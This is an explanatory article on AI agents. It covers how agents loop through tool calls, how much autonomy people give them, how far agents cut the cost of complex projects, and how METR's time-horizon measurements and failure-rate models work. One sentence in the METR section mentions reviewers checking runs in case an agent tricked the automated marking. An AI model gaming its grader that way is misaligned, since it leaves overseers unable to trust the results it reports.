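# AI agents and the cost of complex projects: can one non-expert now direct large operations?

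## What an AI agent is and how using one differs from asking a chatbot

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which takes in text and produces text) running in a loop. It receives a goal, chooses an action, carries it out through other software, reads the result, and continues until it judges that the goal is met. A chatbot can use the same model, but it only answers the person's questions and leaves every step outside the conversation to them.

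Two of the most widely studied agents are Codex, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and Claude Code, from its competitor Anthropic. Both began as tools for programmers, but many people in other jobs now use them too. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by June 2026, about a fifth of them knowledge workers outside software development, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

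Complex projects have usually needed several people, because one person rarely has all the skills or enough hours. If an agent does the work, the person who sets the goal and accepts or rejects the result (the director) needs fewer skills and less time. It is much less clear how far this holds when the director is a non-expert, meaning someone who could neither do the specialist steps nor reliably judge whether the agent did them well. The same saving that gets a small organisation a working computer system might also help someone who wants to do large-scale damage. How much an agent helps in any of these cases depends on what it does and what it leaves to the human.

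### From goal to stop

A shop owner might ask an agent to fix the order form on the shop's website, which has stopped sending confirmation emails. The model receives this goal as text, along with a list of tools it may use to open files, run commands and search the web. It then writes a plan, which might be to check the form's code, then the mail settings, then send a test message. The plan is only more text, and the model can drop it at any point.

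The next step, which plain chat lacks, is a tool call. A language model can only write text, so it can't open a file itself. Instead, it writes a line in a fixed format with the name of one tool and the input for it. Ordinary software around the model detects the line, opens the file on a real computer, adds the contents to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If the file shows an expired mail password, the model revises the plan and makes a different call. If the test message bounces, it tries something else. The loop ends when the model writes a reply with no tool call, the software reaches a limit on steps or money, or the owner steps in.

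The programmer Simon Willison has a shorter definition, which appears in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026): an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, gives a sense of how many times the loop repeats. A typical session had about four prompts from the person, and each prompt set off around ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred.

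The model decides when the job is finished, and it can be wrong. One remedy is to have a second model check each result. In a feature described in Anthropic's *Code w/ Claude SF 2026 recap*, the developer writes down what a good result looks like, and the second model sends the agent back until the work passes. On Anthropic's internal benchmarks, this raised success by up to 10 points on the hardest problems, which suggests that a fair number of agents had been stopping too early.

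Agents also pause for user input. By Anthropic's count, when Claude Code stops on its own, the most common reason is to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of these stops). Another 12% are to request passwords or access it lacks, and 11% are to request approval.

### The software around the model

Programmers call that surrounding software the scaffold. It gives the model its tools, memory and loop, and it accounts for most of the difference between a chatbot and an agent that use the same model. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) separates three things that people often confuse. The tools determine what an agent can access. For example, ChatGPT cannot read a user's Google Drive until the user turns on a tool that connects to it. The configuration determines how often the agent must check with somebody. The model and the agent's memory determine how complicated a goal it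 can pursue.

The scaffold has to provide memory because the model retains nothing from one run to the next. The model can use only the text in its context window, which has a maximum length. A job of several hours overflows the window, so the scaffold has the model summarize its progress and save notes to files it can reopen later. This works, but if a note omits the reason for an early decision, the agent may later undo that decision without any sign that something has gone wrong.

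An agent can also start another agent, called a subagent, by making a tool call that hands over one piece of the job. The subagent works in its own context window, and the first agent then reads its report. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) allows for this by defining an agent's user as whoever issues the first request, human or AI. By that definition, an agent can be a user and a tool at the same time. A person who typed a single instruction may have several agents at work, most of them started by other agents.

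### Autonomy comes in degrees

Autonomy is how much an agent decides and does between one human decision and the next. Engineers graded machines this way long before language models. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work, and the car industry has its own levels for self-driving. Feng and colleagues propose five levels for AI agents, and name each after the role that remains for the user:

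1. Operator. The user plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request, for example with search terms when the user opens a browser.
2. Collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, they split the tasks, and the user can take over any of the agent's share.
3. Consultant. The agent leads and asks for preferences or expertise. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take the controls.
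4. Approver. The agent comes back only for a green light in risky situations specified beforehand.
5. Observer. The agent runs by itself and the user can watch.

Their main claim is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised.

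*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, instead treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree and draws no line between agents and other AI systems. A system's agenticness depends on four things: how hard and varied its goals are, how complicated its surroundings are, how well it copes with the unexpected, and how reliably it can reach its goals with little human help or supervision.

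The two accounts treat reliability differently. A system that runs unsupervised and botches the job scores low for Shavit and colleagues, but can sit at level 5 for Feng and colleagues. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the field and found no standard definition, even among the leading companies. OpenAI emphasises that an agent accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasises that the model directs its own process and use of tools. The paper's own criteria include learning and adaptation, which many commercial "agents" would struggle to meet in any strong sense. Two reports on "agent adoption" may therefore be counting different things.

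For working out what a project demands of people, it is most useful to define an agent by who takes the next step, the model or the person. By this definition, a system is an agent if the model runs in a loop, taking one step after another. How much autonomy it has within that loop can vary, and its reliability is a separate question that has to be settled by measurement.

### One project, two ways

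Suppose the manager of five clinics wants to let patients book appointments online. The manager cannot program and has no budget to hire a programmer.

| Step | With a chatbot | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Say what the service must do | Manager | Manager |
| Choose the design and the software | Model suggests, manager picks | Agent, after a few questions to the manager |
| Write the code | Model, in pieces | Agent |
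| Put the pieces in the right files and install what they need | Manager | Agent |
| Start the program and read the error messages | Manager, who pastes them into the chat | Agent |
| Apply each correction and try again | Manager | Agent |
| Test for double bookings and cancellations | Manager, from the model's checklist | Agent, which writes and runs the tests |
| Open and pay for a hosting account | Manager | Manager, who then gives the agent access |
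| Put the service online and load the opening hours | Manager, following instructions | Agent |
| Decide that it is fit for patients | Manager | Manager |

With the chatbot, the model writes all the difficult text and the manager still does eight of the ten steps alone. A manager who doesn't know what a file path is can get stuck at the fourth row with perfectly good code on the screen. With the agent, the manager does three steps. They are to say what to build, to open the doors that need a legal identity and a bank card, and to accept the result. The human stops being the one who executes. (The bill is another matter, and so is whether this manager can tell a safe booking service from one that leaks patient records.)

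The table is an illustration, but recorded use roughly matches it. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex usage data by OpenAI and university economists, found that people mostly ask Codex to produce something, whereas nearly half of the prompts in an earlier study of ChatGPT were requests for information or advice.

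The manager who cannot program is also a realistic example. In Claude Code sessions that produced code, people outside software occupations reached what Anthropic calls verified success 29% of the time, compared with 34% for people in software jobs. Verified success means that a model reading the transcript judged the goal met and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. Anthropic could not see what happened afterwards, so the successes may include programs that were thrown away the next day.

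### Hard cases

A chatbot with web search already calls tools in a loop when it searches, reads, and searches again with better terms. But its tools only fetch information, and once it has answered, the middle column of the table again describes the clinic manager's situation. It seems fair to call it a small agent for finding things out, within what is otherwise chat-based use. A product's name also doesn't reliably show whether it is being used as an agent. Johnston and colleagues report that in one week of June 2026, 21.9% of ChatGPT turns and 60.3% of Codex turns called at least one external tool, so about two in five Codex turns called none.

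A nightly script might feed each new email from patients to a model and file it under "cancellation", "new booking" or "question" according to the model's reply. This script isn't an agent, even if it handles thousands of messages with no human involved, because a programmer fixed the sequence of steps in advance and the model doesn't decide which comes next. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, ranks systems by how much the model controls the flow of the program. At the lowest level, the model has no effect on the flow. At the next, it picks between branches that a programmer wrote, as in the email sorter. Further up, it chooses tools and their inputs, and above that it decides which step comes next and whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

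That scale is awkward to apply to coding agents. They routinely write and run new code, so a quick reading puts them at the top even when a person approves every command. Mitchell and colleagues reserve "fully autonomous" for systems that do this "beyond predefined constraints", so whether a coding agent qualifies depends mostly on what the constraints are.

The most important case for a non-expert director is an agent that must ask permission at every step. It is still an agent, because the model picks each action and the scaffold performs it, while the person only says yes or no. It fits the five levels badly, because constant approval is typical of level 1, where the user does the planning, but this agent plans for itself. At any level, how often an agent asks permission is a setting that can be changed. Claude Code asks before each action by default, yet Anthropic found that people with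 fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped watching. Some products now ask for less approval by default. Anthropic's October 2026 release notes for Claude Science list a mode that runs code without asking about every step and is on by default wherever it is available (Anthropic, 2026).

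The setting may matter less for the clinic manager than it appears to. Someone who cannot read a command learns little from a request to approve it and will probably click yes.

### What people use agents for

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, has made the broadest count of the tools available to agents. Since November 2024, developers have had a common standard for offering tools to agents, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They publish the tools in small packages called servers, mostly in public, so the tools can be counted. Stein gathered 73,338 candidate packages and kept the 19,388 that were genuine, which held 177,436 tools created up to February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into three types: perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something, such as a file or a bank balance. Fourteen experts checked a hundred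 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time. To estimate usage, Stein matched 3,854 of the packages to their monthly download counts.

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of package downloads. Business management, finance and customer service came second, with 18% of tools and 5% of downloads. The larger change was the rise of action tools from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because developers adopted general tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. The number of packages that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 in the thirteen months to February 2026. In high-stakes occupations, the tools were mostly used for the safer parts of the job. For example, a medical tool might process images but not authorise a prescription.

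Downloads measure installations, so a developer who tries a package for one afternoon counts as much as a company that relies on it. The method also credits each installation to every tool in the package, and it misses private tools. Action tools made up only 36% of published tools, as opposed to downloads. The shift toward action is probably real, since it was even stronger among packages from registered companies (21% to 71%), but the exact level is unreliable. A separate source also supports the finding that software dominates. In Anthropic's sample of about a million tool calls from its business customers, software made up nearly half, and no other field passed a few percent.

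In early 2026, people mostly gave agents little independence. The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code was about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand stretches nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. Anthropic reads this as a sign that models can handle more independence than people give them, and notes that the rise was smooth, when new models should have produced jumps. That is plausible, but elapsed time is a poor measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner. In a survey that Stein cites, 68% of the organisations deploying agents also restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a human stepped in.

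Use is heavier at OpenAI, where the median employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on a single day in June 2026, Johnston and colleagues found, though those hours may include several agents running at once. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully for the company's researchers had needed at least one human intervention.

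## What a complex project costs and which parts agents can reduce

Claims that AI has made some piece of work cheaper usually refer to hours. Hours are only part of what a project takes, and an agent that saves most of them may leave the project nearly as expensive as before. The full cost has six parts:

- Work hours, meaning the time people spend on the project.
- Skill, meaning the extra price of an hour from someone who can do a specialist step, or the time it would take to learn that step.
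- Coordination, which covers finding people, agreeing terms, explaining the job, waiting for one another and fitting the pieces together.
- Materials and access, such as equipment, premises, accounts, licences and permissions.
- Failed attempts, meaning everything spent on versions that did not work.
- Risk of discovery, which is the chance that someone who would stop or punish the project finds out about it, multiplied by what that would cost. For a booking website this is zero. For a crime it can outweigh everything else, and it grows with each helper who might talk.

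People can often substitute skill, hours and failed attempts for one another. A clinic manager who wants online booking could hire a programmer (skill), spend a year of weekends learning to program (hours), or guess and start again each time the system breaks (failed attempts).

### Planning and execution

A chatbot mainly reduces the work of planning a project. It finds information that used to take an afternoon of searching or a call to a specialist, and drafts the plan, letter or code. An agent also reduces the work of carrying out the project and one part of coordination, which is passing tasks from one step to the next.

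*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why this makes such a difference. It presents an economic model of a job as a series of steps that must all succeed. A person can do a step by hand, ask an AI to do it and check the output, or leave it inside a chain of AI steps and check only the final output. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. A chatbot needs a separate request and check for each of the three middle steps, whereas an agent can do all three in one go, so the data scientist checks only the finished report.

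In the model, that check takes the same effort however many steps came before it. A longer chain therefore adds chances to fail (the next section calculates these) but no extra checking. It can even be worthwhile to give the AI a step that a person would do better, because having the person do it would split the chain in two and add a check at the split. The assumption of equal effort is optimistic, since a wrong number fetched in step two can be very hard to spot in a well-written report.

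Recorded use fits the model reasonably well. Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of which tasks AI can do with Anthropic's data on which tasks people give it. AI-executed steps were next to each other far more often than they would be by chance, and similar steps went to AI more often when their neighbours did. Among workflows with the same share of AI-suitable steps, AI did less of the work when those steps were scattered. These are correlations, and a language model supplied the order of the steps for part of the data, though its orderings agreed fairly well with real business records where the researchers could compare them. If the researchers are right, a mid-project step that AI can't do adds more to the cost than the hours spent on it, because it brings the person back in.

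Agents can also keep going through repeated failures at much lower cost than humans, as Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?*, and they expect people to attempt things they would never have hired anyone to do. This helps when a failure costs little and can be undone, like a failed test on a private copy of a website, but it helps much less when failures use up materials.

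### Why large projects needed organisations

Coordination is the least visible part of the cost and a main reason why organisations, rather than individuals, have run large projects. Economists of the 1930s usually described an economy coordinated by prices, where anyone who needs something can buy it. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why anyone would then set up a firm, and answered that using the market has its own cost. The buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each purchase, often before knowing exactly what the job will require. An employer makes one loose contract with each worker and settles the details as they come up. Coase argued that a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying the same thing outside.

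Projects need many people partly because specialists are better at their work. A surgeon who operates every day does it better than a doctor who operates now and then. But somebody has to fit the specialists' work together, and Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, express the trade-off as a subtraction:

*y* = *B*(*H*, *n*) − *C*(*n*)

Here *y* is net output per member of a team of *n* people. *B* is output per member before coordination costs, and it rises with specialisation and with general knowledge, *H*. *C* is the cost per member of coordinating the team. The best team size is the point where one more specialist would add as much to *C* as to *B*. Coordination costs explain why most pediatricians don't specialise in a single childhood disease. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, and would otherwise have to visit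 several doctors to find out.

Software managers know the problem from Frederick Brooks's 1975 essay collection, *The Mythical Man-Month*. If everyone on a project must coordinate with everyone else, *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Three people make 3 pairs, ten make 45 and fifty make 1,225. Newcomers also need training. In one of Brooks's examples, three people have four months for a job, but the first month's work takes two months, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them, using three unplanned person-months in all, and the project finishes as late as if the manager had added no one.

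The pair count is a worst case, since real organisations use hierarchies so that most pairs of people never need to talk. Still, a smaller team can save more than the wages of the people it no longer needs, because it also has less to coordinate. If agents let three people do what ten did, headcount falls by 70% and the number of pairs by 93%.

Agents can also do some of the work that made markets expensive to use, which Shahidi and colleagues list as learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. *Going Headless?* (2026) applies this idea to companies that sell ready-made AI services for accounting, law or healthcare. Their customers could always have bought the parts separately, but they were unwilling to hire an integrator because getting the parts to work together cost more than the premium on the bundle. An agent now does the integrator's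 job.

It is unclear whether organisations will shrink as a result. In Becker and Murphy's terms, an agent that supplies specialist knowledge makes an additional human specialist less valuable, which favours smaller teams, while an agent that makes people easier to coordinate favours larger ones. Coase noted a similar ambiguity about the telephone. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that the efficient firm may get smaller, though unevenly, because governance rules and the cost of switching record systems keep some parts together. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the opposite possibility, that cheap coordination lets one firm hold more capabilities and spread into many markets. For what one person can do, the size of the average firm matters less than the size of the smallest group able to finish a given project. That group could get smaller even while the biggest companies grow.

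Coordination costs don't fall to zero, either. Groups of agents have their own, and *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) counts among them the delay and text that each hand-off takes, the details that drop out when one agent summarises for another, gradual shifts in meaning, and checking. There may also be a floor on the human side. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models the share of a manager's time that each team member takes up as

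*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*)/(1 + *γK*)

where *c*₀ is the share without AI, *K* is the amount of AI, *γ* is how effective it is, and *f* is what remains for consequential decisions that nobody can cheaply try out first, such as an editor's decision to run a contested story. Suppose each person takes a tenth of the manager's time today, so the limit is ten people. If the floor is a fiftieth, the limit can approach fifty and never pass it, however good the AI becomes. If the floor is zero, there is no limit. Nobody has measured the floor, and Farach cautions that the model describes managers of people, so applying it to someone who directs agents would need a separate test.

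### The share that stays expensive

Suppose agents make a share *s* of a project's cost *k* times cheaper and leave the rest alone. The untouched part is 1 − *s*, and the other part shrinks to *s*/*k*. As a fraction of the original, the remaining cost is

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after a 1967 argument by Gene Amdahl about how far extra processors can speed up a computer. A few values show how it behaves:

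| Share of cost that agents reduce | Cost left if that share gets 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 28% | 20.8% | 20% |
| 99% | 10.9% | 2.0% | 1% |

If agents take over the work that accounts for 80% of a project's cost and do it for a hundredth of the price, about 21% of the original cost remains, nearly all of it for work the agents don't do. Making the agents free would save less than one more percentage point. Extending them to 99% of the cost, at the same hundredfold reduction, would cut the remainder from 21% to about 2%. These percentages are shares of cost, which can differ widely from shares of steps. An agent that does seven of a project's ten steps may cover 95% of the cost or 20%.

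The same arithmetic explains why two speedup figures for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from real occupations, differ so much. OpenAI's announcement put AI models at roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than human experts, but that comparison leaves out the time a person spends reviewing the result. *GDPval* (2025) also considered a more realistic routine, in which an expert reviews each output, has the model try again if it is unsatisfactory, and does the task by hand if the model still falls short. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recounts that GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, made work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster under this routine. Reviewing alone takes about 28% of the time the expert would have needed for the whole task, so even a model that never made a mistake could not make the work more than 3.6 times faster unless experts reviewed faster or reviewed less.

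Skipping review saves time but passes the model's errors on to whoever relies on the work. Lijo imagines two analysts using a model to draft a brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, accepts it without checking and finishes in six minutes, with both wrong figures still in the brief.

Economic history also suggests that the share of tasks automated matters more than the price of doing them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimated that US private business would have lost about 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023 if no new tasks had been automated after 1950, even with machines improving at their historical rates on the tasks already automated. The exact figure deserves some caution because they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated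 and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

### The bill for the booking service

The clinic manager had no budget for a programmer, so without AI the booking service would probably not exist. The first column below shows what hiring one would have cost. All figures are illustrative. A specialist's hour costs $100 and the manager's costs $50. The programmer's first 120 hours are split using Brooks's rule of thumb for software schedules, with a third for planning, a sixth for coding and half for testing. In the second column, the programmer has a chatbot write the code and half of the design. In the third, the manager directs an agent and hires nobody. Work the AI takes over costs a hundredth of the human price, and in the third column the costs of hiring and briefing fall by the same factor.

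| Item | No AI | Programmer with a chatbot | Manager with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the service must do (manager, 10 hours) | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Detailed design (40 hours) | $4,000 | $2,020 | $40 |
| Writing the code (20 hours) | $2,000 | $20 | $20 |
| Testing and fixing (60 hours) | $6,000 | $6,000 | $60 |
| Hiring, briefing and meetings (manager, 20 hours) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 |
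| Redoing what came out wrong (15 hours) | $1,500 | $1,500 | $15 |
| Hosting and text messages for a year | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Final check and acceptance (manager, 10 hours) | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Total | $16,000 | $12,040 | $1,645 |

The chatbot saves a quarter of the cost and the agent saves about 90%. Writing code is the most impressive thing the chatbot does, but it was only an eighth of the original cost. Skill isn't listed separately because the hourly rate includes it. If an hour of ordinary office work costs $50, the other $50 of the specialist's hourly rate pays for skill, which adds up to $6,750 in the first column.

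The chatbot column overstates the cost, since a programmer can paste error messages into a chat and fix the errors faster. The agent column probably understates it, because people using Claude Code still make most of the planning decisions. If a person still had to do all the detailed design, the last column would come to $5,605. Hiring an independent specialist to check that the service doesn't leak patient records would add to the cost.

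Suppose that each clinic keeps its appointments on an old computer, and that only a technician licensed by the manufacturer may connect anything to it. Five visits at $600 each add $3,000 to every column. The project now costs $4,645 with an agent, nearly three times as much as before, and $19,000 without AI, so the saving drops from 90% to 76%. Even if the agent were free, the project would still cost $4,500.

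The effect on the schedule is worse. The agent might finish the software in a day, but if the technician is busy for six weeks, the service can't open until then. If the manufacturer refuses to license anyone, the service can't open at all, and the savings on other budget lines are worth nothing. Unlike work hours, materials and access are sometimes unavailable at any price.

### New bottlenecks

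Economists who expect AI's economic benefits to arrive slowly think most of the economy resembles the clinics with the old computers. Once code is easy to produce, testing holds projects up, and once testing is easy too, they wait for a committee that meets four times a year. Jones observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute. In Jones and Tonetti's model, even with unlimited output of every task except one, that one task still limits total output. If AI continues the historical pattern, they project US growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075, compared with about 2% now.

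When agents take over some steps, people have more time for the rest and may do them somewhat better. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb model a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks that haven't been automated. For example, a manager who no longer has to chase programmers can spend longer on the final check. The extra time helps when a project is held up by a lack of attention, but not when it is held up by a licence.

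Some projects, such as writing software, analysing a dataset or translating an archive, can be done entirely on a computer apart from a few decisions and a payment. If agents reduce 99% of the cost of such a project a hundredfold, the whole project becomes about fifty times cheaper. Jones and Tonetti's own results are consistent with this. When they assume the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth accelerates far more, although the full explosion still does not come until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear.

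The two sides can accept the same formula and disagree only about the size of *s*. The economy's average *s* is a poor guide to its value for a single project, because a person with an agent can choose a project with few bottlenecks, while an economy has to produce food and houses regardless of bottlenecks.

That freedom of choice also matters for harm. Jones argues that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they slow the benefits, because damaging one link can be enough to disable a whole chain. The examples given are the hacking of the financial system or a virology lab. This argument concerns how fragile the target is, but the attacker still has to complete a project that requires skill and access and usually carries a high risk of discovery. Agents make that project easy only if they can reduce those requirements and that risk too.

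## How long a job an agent can finish, and how errors add up

The bill for the booking service assumes the agent finishes the job. Its chances depend a good deal on the size of the job, because every extra step is another chance to go wrong. Researchers usually measure how large a job an agent can finish by its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the number of hours a skilled human would need. At the 50% rate, an agent with a two-hour horizon completes about half of two-hour tasks, more of the shorter ones and fewer of the longer ones.

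### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, devised the measure and publishes the best-known figures. It first times people doing the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average suited to times that differ by multiples (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours). Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

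Each agent then makes six separate attempts at every task. Software marks the results, and reviewers go through suspicious runs in case the agent tricked the marking. METR plots success against human time and fits an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on half-hour tasks and 20% of the time on eight-hour tasks.

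The result measures how difficult a task an agent can finish, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work by itself. An agent that succeeds is typically several times faster than the human. The human times come from testers who had never seen the code before, whom METR compares to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who has worked on the same system for years might need far less time. METR thinks of a long task as something like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

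METR published its first results in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). The paper estimated the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, at about 50 minutes. It also found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a 3.3-fold increase each year. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the revision, recent growth looked closer to tenfold a year with the new tasks. By May, even the larger set was almost too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

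How useful a 50% success rate is depends on what happens to the failures. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, on the AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, argues that a system with a 16-hour horizon is enormously valuable to a developer who reviews everything and throws away the bad half, but disastrous for a company that sends the output straight to customers. Such a company would need a success rate between 95% and 99.9%.

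### The November 2026 update

METR published a larger revision on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) studied abilities that matter for automating AI research. They added some tasks that are far longer than those in the old set and others that are more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task frontier models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. This is again about a tenfold increase each year.

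The human times are less reliable than before because most of those in the new set, including those for the longest tasks, are estimates. This is presumably because paying several professionals to spend weeks on the same test is slow and expensive. If the estimators guessed too low, as people planning software often do, the true horizons are longer than a week, and if they guessed too high, the horizons are shorter. The doubling time would not change if the estimates were off by the same proportion for every task, but it would if the error grew with the length of the task.

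The update also includes tasks that software can't grade. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on coverage in MIT Technology Review. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a similar test when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The five tasks in that evaluation included a dataset of rated conceptual arguments and a competition to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

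Models are improving at judgement as well. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar must be lower than usefulness, since METR's staff wanted none of the designs. METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time for the improvement, and its researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

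The difference is likely due in part to how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics, where software can check thousands of answers a day. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, which may take a year to prove right or wrong. So the tasks that are easiest to measure are also the ones models have been trained on most, and a horizon of a work week applies best to those tasks.

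### A constant chance of failure

The simplest account of why long tasks go wrong treats a task as a row of steps, any of which can ruin it. If each step fails with probability *ε*, independently of the others, then *n* steps all succeed with probability (1 − *ε*)^*n*. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses this to explain why horizons can grow so quickly. The number of steps an agent can complete at a success rate *q* is

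*n* = ln *q* / ln(1 − *ε*) ≈ ln(1/*q*) / *ε*

An agent that fails one step in a hundred has a 50% chance of finishing a job of about 69 steps. If it fails one in two hundred, it has the same chance of finishing a job of about 138 steps. Halving the error rate in this way barely changes the agent's score on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of the job it can finish half the time.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a version of this in which the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work the task contains. The chance of success then halves with each additional horizon's worth of work, like the survival of a radioactive atom:

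*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

A task twice as long as the horizon succeeds 25% of the time, and one ten times as long succeeds about once in a thousand. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives *t* = *h* × log₂(1/0.8), so the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 of the 50% horizon for every agent. METR publishes both, which allows a check. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives the figures for two OpenAI models of 2025:

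| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | 80% horizon from METR | METR's 80% horizon as a share of its 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |

Both agents are less reliable on short tasks than the model implies. Two pairs can't settle much, but a broader analysis by Gus Hamilton points the same way, and Ord has changed position because of it. Hamilton fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

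*p* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's original model. If *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found *k* significantly below 1 for every AI model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepts that the failure rate probably isn't constant, and puts the typical *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With those values the formula gives these success rates:

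| Length of task | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | Humans (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Ord's first model therefore underestimated agents' success rates on very long tasks and overestimated them on short ones. The correction shortens the tasks an agent can be expected to finish with near-certainty. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours. With a constant failure rate, it would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to 35 minutes, but with *k* at 0.6, only on tasks of up to about two minutes. Both numbers are extrapolations far from the data. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons about twenty times as long, so Ord regards horizons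 at that level as very uncertain.

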